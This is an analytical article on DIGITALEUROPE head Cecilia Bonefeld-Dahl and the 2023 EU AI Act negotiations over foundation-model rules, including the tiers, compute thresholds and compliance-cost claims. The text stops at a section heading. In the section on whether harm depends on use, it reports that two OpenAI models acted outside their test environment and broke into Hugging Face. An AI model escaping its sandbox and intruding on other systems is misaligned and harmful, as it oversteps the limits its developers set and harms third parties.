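# Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl and the dispute over foundation model rules in the EU AI Act, 2023

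## Who is Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, and what was being negotiated?

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is the Director General of DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association that represents the technology industry before European Union institutions. In the second half of 2023, those institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Bonefeld-Dahl argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the foundation models they are built on. Developers train a foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks.

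She came to the job from business. According to the European Commission's biography, *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, she has more than 25 years' experience in information and communications technology (ICT). She held international posts at IBM and Oracle, built up smaller companies in Europe and China, and founded GlobeIT, a cloud provider that also installed business software from the German company SAP. She also chaired the board of Denmark's national ICT association.

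She had also advised the Commission as a member of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside experts, and had belonged to a group that advised NATO's Secretary General on emerging technologies. She sits on the Commission's forum on European standardisation. This is somewhat relevant to the AI Act because companies can follow agreed technical standards to show that a high-risk system complies.

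### For whom she spoke

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper of 16 October, ends with a list of the association's members, 105 corporations and 41 national trade associations that together represent more than 45,000 businesses. The corporations included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train large models. They also included Airbus, Siemens, SAP, Bosch, banks, drug makers and the watch company Swatch. Many companies in this second group were more likely to buy or adapt a foundation model than to build one.

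This mix of members makes it harder to see the association as a mouthpiece for the large American developers. Duties on models would fall on members such as Google and Meta, while duties on uses would fall on whoever builds or runs the finished product, which in medicine could mean Philips or Siemens Healthineers, also members. The association therefore had reason to resist heavy duties on models and still ask developers to share information with their customers, and its October paper did both.

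The list did not include three developers at the centre of the 2023 debate: OpenAI (the American company behind ChatGPT), France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. It shows only direct corporate members, so any of the three could still have been linked through a national association. Aleph Alpha joined a statement by the European AI Forum, a non-profit body for Europe's AI companies, whose position differed from DIGITALEUROPE's.

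### A law built around uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with what it called a risk-based approach, under which duties depend on how risky a use of AI is. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act's four risk categories. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk uses, which threaten people's health, safety or rights. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses carry no specific duties.

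A system is classed as high-risk because of its context. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) gives immigration, critical infrastructure and education as examples, and traces the idea to an earlier Commission White Paper, which considered both the sector and the intended use. The Commission expected the category to stay fairly small. In its impact assessment, as DIGITALEUROPE noted, it assumed that about 10 per cent of AI systems entering the EU market would be high-risk.

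All this depends on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of that use. A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its own work. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to EU product safety law. It suits a lift or a pacemaker, but suits a language model much less well.

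DIGITALEUROPE's October paper contrasted a customer service chatbot with a medical diagnosis tool. Suppose that two companies license the same language model to build these products. Under the 2021 design, the chatbot's provider would have to do little more than tell customers they are talking to a machine. The diagnosis tool would very probably count as high-risk, as most medical technology does under the Act, so its provider would have to manage risks, document the system and arrange for human oversight.

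The model itself fits neither category, because its developer did not build it for a particular purpose. This creates a practical problem for the maker of the diagnosis tool, which has to answer for the quality of the whole product even though another company chose the training data and ran the early tests.

By 2023 negotiators were using two overlapping terms for this kind of technology. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems as those with a wide range of possible uses, whether or not the developers intended them. The Parliament preferred to define the underlying model. Its draft, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, described a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale",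 designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. By these definitions, ChatGPT is a GPAI system whose language model is a foundation model.

The final Act dropped the second term. As Gstrein and colleagues explain, it refers to general-purpose AI *models*, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and general-purpose AI *systems*, which are built on such models.

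### The Council's Articles 4b and 4c

The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, settled its position first. The Slovenian presidency had put an article on GPAI systems into an early draft, and later presidencies reworked it. The member states' ambassadors unanimously backed the final wording on 18 November 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022), and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the governments had agreed on their text before ChatGPT made foundation models a public issue.

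Under Article 4b, the provider of a GPAI system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to GPAI in implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) noted that a detailed impact assessment would have to come before those acts. Providers would then check their own conformity, keep technical documentation for ten years and give the companies building on their systems the information they needed to comply.

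Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions for use explicitly excluded every high-risk use. The provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it. So the developer in the example could rule out medical diagnosis, along with every other high-risk use, and the maker of the diagnosis tool would have to find another model.

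Industry disliked the arrangement. Bitkom, the German digital association and a member of DIGITALEUROPE, objected in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that any inclusion of GPAI undermined the risk-based approach. It also complained that the Council had left the central question of what GPAI providers must do to the Commission. The second complaint is hard to dismiss. Almost any capable language model "may be used" for something high-risk, so the reach of Article 4b depended on the exclusion clause, and the burden it placed on providers depended on rules that nobody had yet written.

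### The Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's public release, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new Article 28b placed duties on every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how the model was later used. It made no exception for open-source models, and it applied equally to models sold on their own, embedded in a product or offered as an online service.

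The table sets out the duties in the text that the European Parliament adopted.

| Part of Article 28b | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|
| 2(a) Risk | Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law; document the risks that remain |
| 2(b) Data | Use only datasets under suitable data governance, with checks on sources and possible bias |
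| 2(c) Quality | Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with methods such as evaluation by independent experts |
| 2(d) Environment | Apply standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, once such standards exist; make consumption measurable |
| 2(e) Documentation | Write technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the model can meet their own duties |
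| 2(f) Management | Set up a quality management system |
| 2(g) Registration | Enter the model in an EU database |
| 3 Record-keeping | Keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years |
| 4 Generative AI only | Meet the Act's transparency duties, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted training data |

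Several of these duties concern things that only the developer controls, such as the choice of training data or the security of the model itself. The duty on risk is awkward in a law organised around uses, because the developer of a language model would have to foresee harms from chatbots, diagnosis tools and products that nobody had yet thought of, although the article required only what was reasonably foreseeable and in line with the state of the art. Article 28b also did not distinguish between models by size or capability. A small company with a modest open-source model had the same list of duties as OpenAI, though the "appropriate" level of each quality could vary.

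The Parliament kept the rules on uses. Under its version of Article 28, a company that substantially modified a GPAI system in a way that made it high-risk became its provider and took on all the duties for high-risk systems. The original provider then had to supply documentation and other relevant information, along with any technical access or other help the new provider needed to comply. The provider of a foundation model had to give the same help when another company built the model directly into a high-risk system. For the diagnosis tool, this meant that both the model's developer and the tool's maker had duties, and that the maker had a legal right to the developer's help.

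### The Spanish presidency's three tiers

On the evening of the vote, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened their trilogue, the closed talks in which the three institutions agree the text of a law. They met again in July and early October, mostly to discuss less controversial matters. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments. It proposed a compromise on foundation models in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors dated 17 October. Under this tiered approach, more obligations would apply to the most capable models than to the rest.

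Every provider of a foundation model would document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider would also run standard evaluations, inform the companies building on the model and let them test it.

"Very capable" foundation models would face more obligations. Outside red-teamers, vetted by a new AI Office, would look for weaknesses before release. The provider would need a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including risks to society such as mass disinformation, and independent auditors would check compliance afterwards. To decide which models were very capable, the presidency suggested counting the arithmetic operations used in training, known as FLOPs. The threshold would be set to cover the strongest models expected in 2024 or 2025, but the presidency gave no number. A provider whose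 model exceeded the threshold could argue that it should not be classed as very capable, and the Office could in exceptional cases add a model that fell below it.

The remaining tier covered GPAI systems with very wide use, provisionally those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Their providers would also face outside red-teaming and have to manage risks, even if the underlying model was not especially capable. The presidency also kept the core of the Council's earlier idea, which was that every GPAI provider would state whether it allowed high-risk uses, and would either meet the high-risk requirements for the uses it allowed or take measures to detect and prevent such uses.

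Critics immediately objected to the use of computing power as a yardstick. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, argued on 24 October that the number of operations had no bearing on a model's risk and that any fixed figure would soon need updating. They overstated the point, and they were wrong that the count generally relates to CPUs and not to GPUs, since developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar chips. But the presidency itself had called training compute a proxy, derived from research on language models alone.

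These companies proposed tiers based on openness rather than computing power. All foundation models would require documentation and internal red-teaming. Developers that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties, while closed models would also face outside red-teaming and regular audits. At least one prominent European developer was therefore willing to accept binding duties on models in October 2023, provided that they fell hardest on its closed competitors.

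The negotiators discussed the tiers that same day. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote afterwards that a deal on a tiered approach had seemed within reach, and that the Parliament had given up its plan for rules covering all foundation models. The claim about the Parliament goes a little too far, since the Spanish note still placed basic transparency duties on all of them. The Council of the EU reported that the two sides had agreed on how to classify high-risk systems and had explored possible compromises on foundation models, without settling on any. The presidency had planned the next political trilogue for 6 December.

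## What did she say during 2023?

Bonefeld-Dahl's own statements on the AI Act in 2023 are short, mostly quotations of a few sentences in press releases that DIGITALEUROPE issued on the day of a vote or a deal. The longer arguments come from a position paper by the association and a joint letter she signed with 32 others.

Her starting point was her response to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. In DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), she welcomed the risk-based approach, which the expert group she sat on had recommended. She worried that small software firms would come under product rules "designed years ago for physical products". She wanted the EU to help them through sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Neither she nor the proposal mentioned foundation models.

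### A cautious welcome in May and June

On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament adopted their version of the Act. Inside Privacy reported that it already contained duties for providers of foundation models. Bonefeld-Dahl responded the same day in DIGITALEUROPE's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023). She said that "at first glance" the text "strikes a good balance", though the association would keep working on the finer details.

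She brought up generative AI herself, but only to say that businesses needed clarity about how the law would affect them. She also asked for technical standards, alignment with the United States and time to test the rules on companies before they took effect. She did not object to the foundation model duties in these remarks. But she was speaking on the day of the vote about a long set of amendments, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that she approved of those duties.

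The full Parliament voted on the text on 14 June. In DIGITALEUROPE's *'A text we can work with'* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl called it "something we can work with and a good basis for further discussions". She found the scope more precise than before and welcomed self-assessment, under which companies check their own compliance.

On general-purpose AI, she said it was right that "deployers of high-risk uses should have most of the obligations". She used "deployers" loosely, since the Act places most high-risk duties on the provider of the finished system. She probably meant the companies that turn a model into a high-risk product, rather than the model's developer. If so, Article 28 of the Parliament's text did roughly what she wanted. The text also contained Article 28b, which she did not mention.

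She complained about "two extra assessments" that she considered unnecessary. One dealt with fundamental rights, which she thought the Act already protected elsewhere. The other dealt with sustainability, which she said had nothing to do with risk and which other EU laws sufficiently covered. She may have been thinking partly of the energy-saving duty in Article 28b. She did not, however, object to the idea of model developers having duties.

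In June, DIGITALEUROPE printed six recommendations below her remarks, mostly about investment, standards and help for small companies. One asked for more clarity on scope because "late discussions on general-purpose systems" might bring in more companies than the Commission had envisaged. The association did not ask the negotiators to drop the subject.

Her next known statement on AI came on 13 September, after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's annual address to the Parliament. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), she praised plans to cut reporting duties and regretted the "pessimistic portrayal of AI", but did not mention foundation models.

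On 10 October she helped moderate an event on the Act at the Parliament. The programme, in DIGITALEUROPE's *The AI Act* (2023), lists as speakers four members of the Parliament who were working on the law and Cédric O, co-founding adviser to Mistral. It does not record what she said. The Danish, German and French press does not appear to have quoted her on foundation models in the second half of the year.

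### The association's paper of 16 October

DIGITALEUROPE set out its objections to Article 28b in an October paper, four months after the plenary vote. The paper compares the Parliament's position with the Council's and lists three policy staff as contacts. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DIGITALEUROPE, but the paper does not quote her, so its wording should not be attributed to her.

The paper was not hostile to the Act, and the association preferred several of the Parliament's ideas to the Council's, including a test of "significant risk" for classifying systems as high-risk. On general-purpose AI, it said it was hard to predict which institution's approach would work best without stifling innovation. It added that the Commission's impact assessment had not analysed such rules and that there was little data on their economic effects.

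The association criticised the Council's Articles 4b and 4c because they could extend the requirements for high-risk AI to all general-purpose systems. It wanted those requirements to apply only to systems with an actual high-risk use. It thought the companies deploying a system were best placed to meet them, with documentation and information from the provider of the general-purpose system. It also wanted companies to be able to settle the details by contract.

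The association wrote that "most proposals" in Article 28b "risk being disproportionate" because they applied regardless of the level of risk. It argued that foundation models were at an early stage, that many companies were still exploring them or might design their own, and that demanding requirements could hold back new applications in Europe, especially in industry.

It then conceded that "some level of risk management, due process, data governance and cybersecurity" was essential, as long as the requirements were "high-level, indicative and aligned with the state of the art". It said developers should deal with "model-level risks" that were within their control and that they could reasonably address during design and development. In its view, they could not mitigate every risk in every product that others built on the model.

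For the medical diagnosis tool, the language model's developer might have to secure the model against attack and check its training data, but would not have to foresee each way the finished tool could mislead a doctor. An Article 28b rewritten along these lines would still have placed duties on developers of foundation models. How firmly those duties would have bound them depends on the meaning of "indicative", which the association did not explain.

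The association also wanted the Parliament to extend its exemption for open-source AI components to foundation models. It argued that European researchers and start-ups needed access to open models because development and training costs kept foundation models in the hands of a few companies. It added that having a wider range of people work on a model could make it safer and less biased. The exemption would also have covered models under "similarly permissive licences", another term it left undefined.

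The association also made several requests about generative AI. It thought that disclosure of copyrighted training data did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, since EU copyright law already allowed rightsholders to opt out of text and data mining. It wanted deployers, who know the final use, to handle content safety where that use called for it. It also warned that labelling AI-generated text would be harder than watermarking images or video, because users edit and refine text.

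Finally, it asked for a transition period of at least 48 months, so that standards and supervisory bodies would be ready. It cited the EU's medical device rules, for which the Commission had needed to propose a delay of at least three and a half years.

The paper is dated one day before the Spanish presidency's note on tiers, and it did not discuss "very capable" models.

### The letter of 23 November

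Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock in the negotiations to 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. The member states planned to meet again on 23 November to look for a common position, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. The association published its joint letter that day.

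Bonefeld-Dahl is the first signatory of DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). Representatives of 32 national associations signed after her, including Bitkom in Germany, Numeum in France and Anitec-Assinform in Italy. All 33 signatories represented trade associations. A Reuters report, *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (Foo, 2023), gave the number of national associations correctly but wrongly called the signatories "the companies".

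The signatories supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. Foo took this as support for the joint proposal by France, Germany and Italy, though the signatories did not name the governments. They saw "a huge opportunity" in foundation models and in the new European companies developing them, and urged negotiators not to "regulate them out of existence" or force them to leave.

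They backed this up with figures on Europe's weak position in AI. Only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75 per cent by 2030. Barely 3 per cent of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, came from the EU. They also wrote that compliance for a single AI product could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000.

The letter contained four recommendations:

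- Keep the risk-based approach at the core of the Act, and do not treat all AI software without an intended purpose as high-risk.
- Align the Act better with existing product safety law, especially in health care.
- Focus any rules on general-purpose AI and foundation models on information sharing, cooperation and help with compliance, and let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves.
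- Rely on existing EU copyright law, which already has provisions that can help with AI-related problems.

The signatories also rejected the idea behind the Spanish tiers. They wrote that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof". They went further than the European AI Forum, which had proposed its own tiers in October. The November signatories did not propose another way to identify the most capable models.

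At least one of the association's members supported the point about health care. Georgina Prodhan, a spokesperson for Siemens Healthineers, told Foo that negotiators showed little interest in the effects on the medical sector: "We are simply collateral damage."

A similar text appeared four days later, and it is easy to confuse the two. Six other associations issued BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which also defended rules based on uses and contained a sentence on copyright almost identical to one in DIGITALEUROPE's October paper. Neither DIGITALEUROPE nor Bonefeld-Dahl signed it. Its signatories were also less categorical about tiers. They wanted any measure of capability to rest on scientific consensus and consultation, which assumes that such a measure is possible.

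### "We have a deal, but at what cost?"

The negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December, after a session that EU Commissioner Thierry Breton put at 37 hours in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) gives Bonefeld-Dahl's reaction in her own words.

"We have a deal, but at what cost?" Bonefeld-Dahl asked. She said the association had fully supported rules that depended on how people use AI, "not the technology itself". In her view, the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had "turned this on its head". She said companies would spend money "on lawyers instead of hiring AI engineers". She worried particularly about small software companies with no experience of product legislation, and wanted Europe to find ways to compensate for the extra burden.

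Below the quotation, DIGITALEUROPE took a milder tone. It said the Act could be "a positive force for AI uptake and innovation" if done right, and that technical work in the following weeks could still settle the remaining issues.

Other groups disagreed about the effect on small companies. In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Meyer (2023) quoted the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, as predicting an exodus of European AI companies and talent. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen European start-ups.

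In December, Bonefeld-Dahl repeated much of what she had said in 2021. She still favoured the risk-based approach and worried about small software firms facing product rules for the first time. But her position on models had hardened. In June she had called a text with extensive model duties workable. In November she signed a request to limit those duties to transparency, and in December she presented the regulation of foundation models as a reversal of the Act's whole approach. The October paper falls between these positions, but it gives the association's view, which is not necessarily her own.

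Her tone hardened even though the rules had become lighter for most model developers. As Meyer summarised the deal, every foundation model would need technical documentation and a summary of its training content, while only models with systemic risks would face adversarial testing and rules on cybersecurity and energy efficiency. Article 28b had placed a much longer list of duties on all foundation models. She did not explain the change in tone, but it may have been tactical. In June the Parliament's text was an opening position, and a polite welcome carried little risk. By November three large governments were resisting binding model rules, so the industry could hope for much more.

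### Was the attempt "last-minute"?

The Parliament's plan to regulate foundation models was at least eight months old when Bonefeld-Dahl called it "last-minute". In April 2023 its lead negotiators had committed in a letter to "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models", and Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) quoted this back to them in August. The duties for foundation models were in the committee text of 11 May and the plenary text of 14 June, and she had commented publicly on both. The Council had agreed on its own rules for general-purpose systems in 2022.

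Not everyone saw such rules as a break with the original design. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) said the June text took conceptually the same approach as the Commission's proposal.

Her phrase makes more sense in light of the Act's full history. The 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators, as Gstrein and colleagues note. The Spanish presidency put the tiers in writing on 17 October, seven weeks before the deal, which left little time to study where to draw the line between ordinary and very capable models.

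Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023) also partly supports her. It described a "twelfth hour discord" over foundation models and said the legislators had seemed on course to finish quickly until October. But that phrase refers to the dispute, and the three governments' opposition brought the talks to a standstill only in November. "Last-minute" therefore fairly describes the tiers, but not the attempt to regulate foundation models. The push to limit the rules to transparency, which she supported, came later than both.

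## Does the case for regulating uses and not models hold up?

In her own 2023 statements, Bonefeld-Dahl said that the law should regulate uses but gave little of the reasoning. The reasoning comes from DIGITALEUROPE's October paper and the November letter she signed.

Supporters of regulating uses rather than models argue that the harm an AI system does depends on what people use it for. The developer of a general model cannot foresee or control every use, whereas the company deploying it knows the setting. In their view, duties on all models therefore add costs to harmless products as well as dangerous ones. They want developers to share documentation with their customers instead, and companies to divide the remaining duties by contract.

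### Does harm depend on use?

The case for regulating uses and not models largely holds up. Before proposing the Act, the Commission paid for a study of AI's risks and the likely costs of regulation. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI risks are "heavily dependent on the context and the specific use". If a language model invents an answer in a customer service chatbot, somebody may wait at home for a parcel that never comes, but if the same model does so in a diagnosis tool, a patient may get the wrong treatment.

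But Renda and colleagues also found that risks can arise at any stage of a product's life, from design onward, and that a failure in the initial data can cause errors for as long as the system runs. Suppose the language model learned from medical texts that describe heart attacks mainly as men experience them. The diagnosis tool could inherit that gap, and so could a triage app that runs on the same model. The gap would come from the model's training, though the amount of harm it did would depend on the use.

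A model can also cause harm before any customer has chosen a use for it. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules for high-risk uses would probably have barely applied to that incident, since it apparently involved no deployer.

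This is a single case, and it came long after the 2023 debate, but it falls within the risks that the European Commission now treats as systemic. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them.

### Who can find and fix a flaw?

DIGITALEUROPE was right that a developer cannot mitigate every risk in every product that others build. That is a reason to limit developers' duties to the model itself, but not to exempt models from duties altogether. In October, the association accepted duties limited to the model.

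Deployers and product makers do know the context, but they often know very little about the model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, made this point early in the debate. (It counts about 45,000 companies in its network, much the same number as DIGITALEUROPE, but it is a separate body.)

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* lists the requirements for high-risk AI that a small company could not meet on its own. Such a company has no access to the original training data, cannot fully document the system and cannot build accuracy and robustness into it. It also cannot guarantee that the developer managed risks and quality properly. It would be "entirely dependent on the good faith" of the developer. The maker of the diagnosis tool would be in this position.

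Renda and colleagues had studied the costs of a similar problem. They concluded that if a company bought an AI system and put it into a product unchanged, it would be cheaper for the developer to get the system certified, because the developer might sell it to other companies too. If the buyer retrained the system on its own data, auditors would probably want to check both datasets, and it would be cheapest for each company to seek certification for its own part.

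They were writing about AI systems in general, two years before Article 28b, so this does not show that the article's particular duties were worth their cost. It does weaken the objection that duties on models waste money on harmless uses. If 200 companies build on one model, one round of tests by the developer can replace many by its customers, and the chatbot's maker pays only a small share of the cost.

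The objection is stronger for small models with few users. A small company with a modest general-purpose language model and a few business customers, who used it only for harmless tasks such as drafting product descriptions, would still have come under Article 28b. It would have had few customers to share the cost, and there would have been little chance of serious harm. But this supports exempting small models or regulating in tiers, and the signatories of the November letter rejected tiers.

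### Dividing duties by contract

The contracts that DIGITALEUROPE favoured could work well between Siemens and Microsoft, because both have lawyers and something to offer each other. But a company with ten employees that buys access to a language model online will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Shortly before the final negotiations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that dominant providers would otherwise use that advantage to shift responsibility for compliance to their customers, especially small ones. The Alliance wanted an outside body to assess these providers' models. It also welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that developed their own.

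The Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, shared Bonefeld-Dahl's principle that "we should only regulate applications on a risk basis", but made an exception for models that dominate the market. The Alliance proposed identifying these models by thresholds for computing power, end users and business users, following the example of the EU's Digital Markets Act.

The Alliance had its own interests, since many of its members buy access to models and would gain if developers did more of the work. But its position shows that a business group could accept the principle of regulating uses and also want binding duties on the largest models. The EU has since given small companies some help that does not depend on their contracts. According to 高, companies that build on a model can now complain to the regulator if they think its provider has fallen short on technical documentation, copyright policy or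 cybersecurity.

### Can anyone measure a "high-impact" model?

The signatories of the November letter said that the concept of a "high-impact" model could not be measured and was not future-proof, but the legislators used it anyway. Under Article 51 of the final Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" can count as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties.

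*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators can establish them with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. On this paper's reading, high capability is not enough, because the model must also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

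The Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the measure that the Spanish presidency had suggested. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

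6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, gives the same figure.

Developers can therefore measure training compute, and regulators can use it to help judge a model's capability. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. But compute measures what went into the model, and doesn't show how good the training data were, how many people use the model or whether its safeguards work.

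It also misses the computing power a model uses after training. Reasoning models, for instance, work through a problem at length before they answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ if the system makes many attempts or reasons for longer when in use. The paper's survey of existing compute thresholds found none that counted computing done after training.

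Specialised models can also fall below the compute threshold. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Despite this, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

Outsiders have difficulty checking the compute count. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ could easily be above or below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on the figures developers report.

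The prediction that the category would become outdated has held up better. In December 2023 the non-profit The Future Society counted two models from private companies above the 10²⁵ threshold, one of them unconfirmed. By about the middle of 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33, and could not rule out another 22. The largest on its list, xAI's Grok-3, used about 46 times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

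The legal definition depends on what the most advanced models can do, but the compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, or increased sixteenfold in two years. A model just above the threshold may now be far behind the best ones, yet the Act still presumes that it matches them.

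The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

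The signatories were right that a fixed number would soon be outdated. But when they claimed more broadly that the concept cannot be measured, they held models to a stricter standard than the Act applies to uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the EU has never presented a specific method for calculating the risks behind the Act's categories.

Estimates of how many systems count as high-risk have also varied widely. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance cited researchers who thought the original definition could cover up to 58 per cent. If a legal category had to be rejected because it can't be measured precisely, it would be hard to keep the category of high-risk uses, which the signatories wanted at the centre of the law.

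### What the €300,000 figure covers

The signatories of the November letter cited "the Commission's own data" for their figure of "well over €300,000" for a company with 50 employees and one AI product. Their footnote refers to page 153 of the study by Renda and colleagues. The study was commissioned work, and its legal notice states that it reflects only the authors' views and that the Commission does not guarantee the data.

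On that page, Renda and colleagues estimate a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Only the top of the range is above €300,000, and not by much. The estimate is for a company without a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures that control how a company designs and checks its products. A company of the same size that already had one would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

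Renda and colleagues divided the costs into a fixed part, which every company pays, and a variable part, which rises with the number of employees. At the upper end, the fixed costs in their table add up to €235,625, and the variable costs for a company of 100 people add up to €165,825. A company of 50 pays all of the fixed costs and half of those variable costs, or about €318,500.

Most of these inputs came from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who drew on his experience with the EU's medical device rules. At a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered his estimates the most realistic. The total includes a full-time employee to look after the system, at €62,400 a year, and roughly €60,000 to €88,000 for outside audits and reviews. Companies allowed to assess their own products, an option Bonefeld-Dahl had welcomed in June, would avoid most or all of the audit and review costs.

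CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, had explained the limits of its figures two years before the letter, in reply to a paper by another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) gave the study's estimates for a company of 100 people, which were €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality management system and €71,400 a year for maintenance. CEPS stressed that the Act required such a system only from providers of high-risk AI, and that only companies without one would bear the full cost. The signatories mentioned neither condition and referred only to an "AI-enabled product".

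The figure is still plausible for some companies. It leaves out legal fees, the cost of a delayed launch and the work of meeting the Act's substantive requirements, on matters such as training data and human oversight. Renda and colleagues put the cost of that work at about 17 per cent of the investment in an AI system for a company starting from nothing. Pellegrino's *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*, a consultant's guest post for the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, estimates the cost for an AI provider with 150 employees at €301,200, or €229,444 with help from publicly funded centres. A small maker of a medical diagnosis tool could well spend €300,000.

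But this figure does not measure the cost of regulating foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE (2022) published it on 5 December 2022, half a year before the Parliament adopted Article 28b, and attributed it then to "some estimates". In its October paper, the association acknowledged that the Commission's impact assessment had not analysed the general-purpose rules.

In the letter, the signatories expressed support for limiting the rules on models immediately after citing the €300,000. But that is the cost of complying with the rules on high-risk uses, which they wanted to keep. Lighter duties on models would not reduce that cost, and might increase it if the diagnosis tool's maker had to do tests that the model's developer had skipped.

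### What Article 28b might have cost developers

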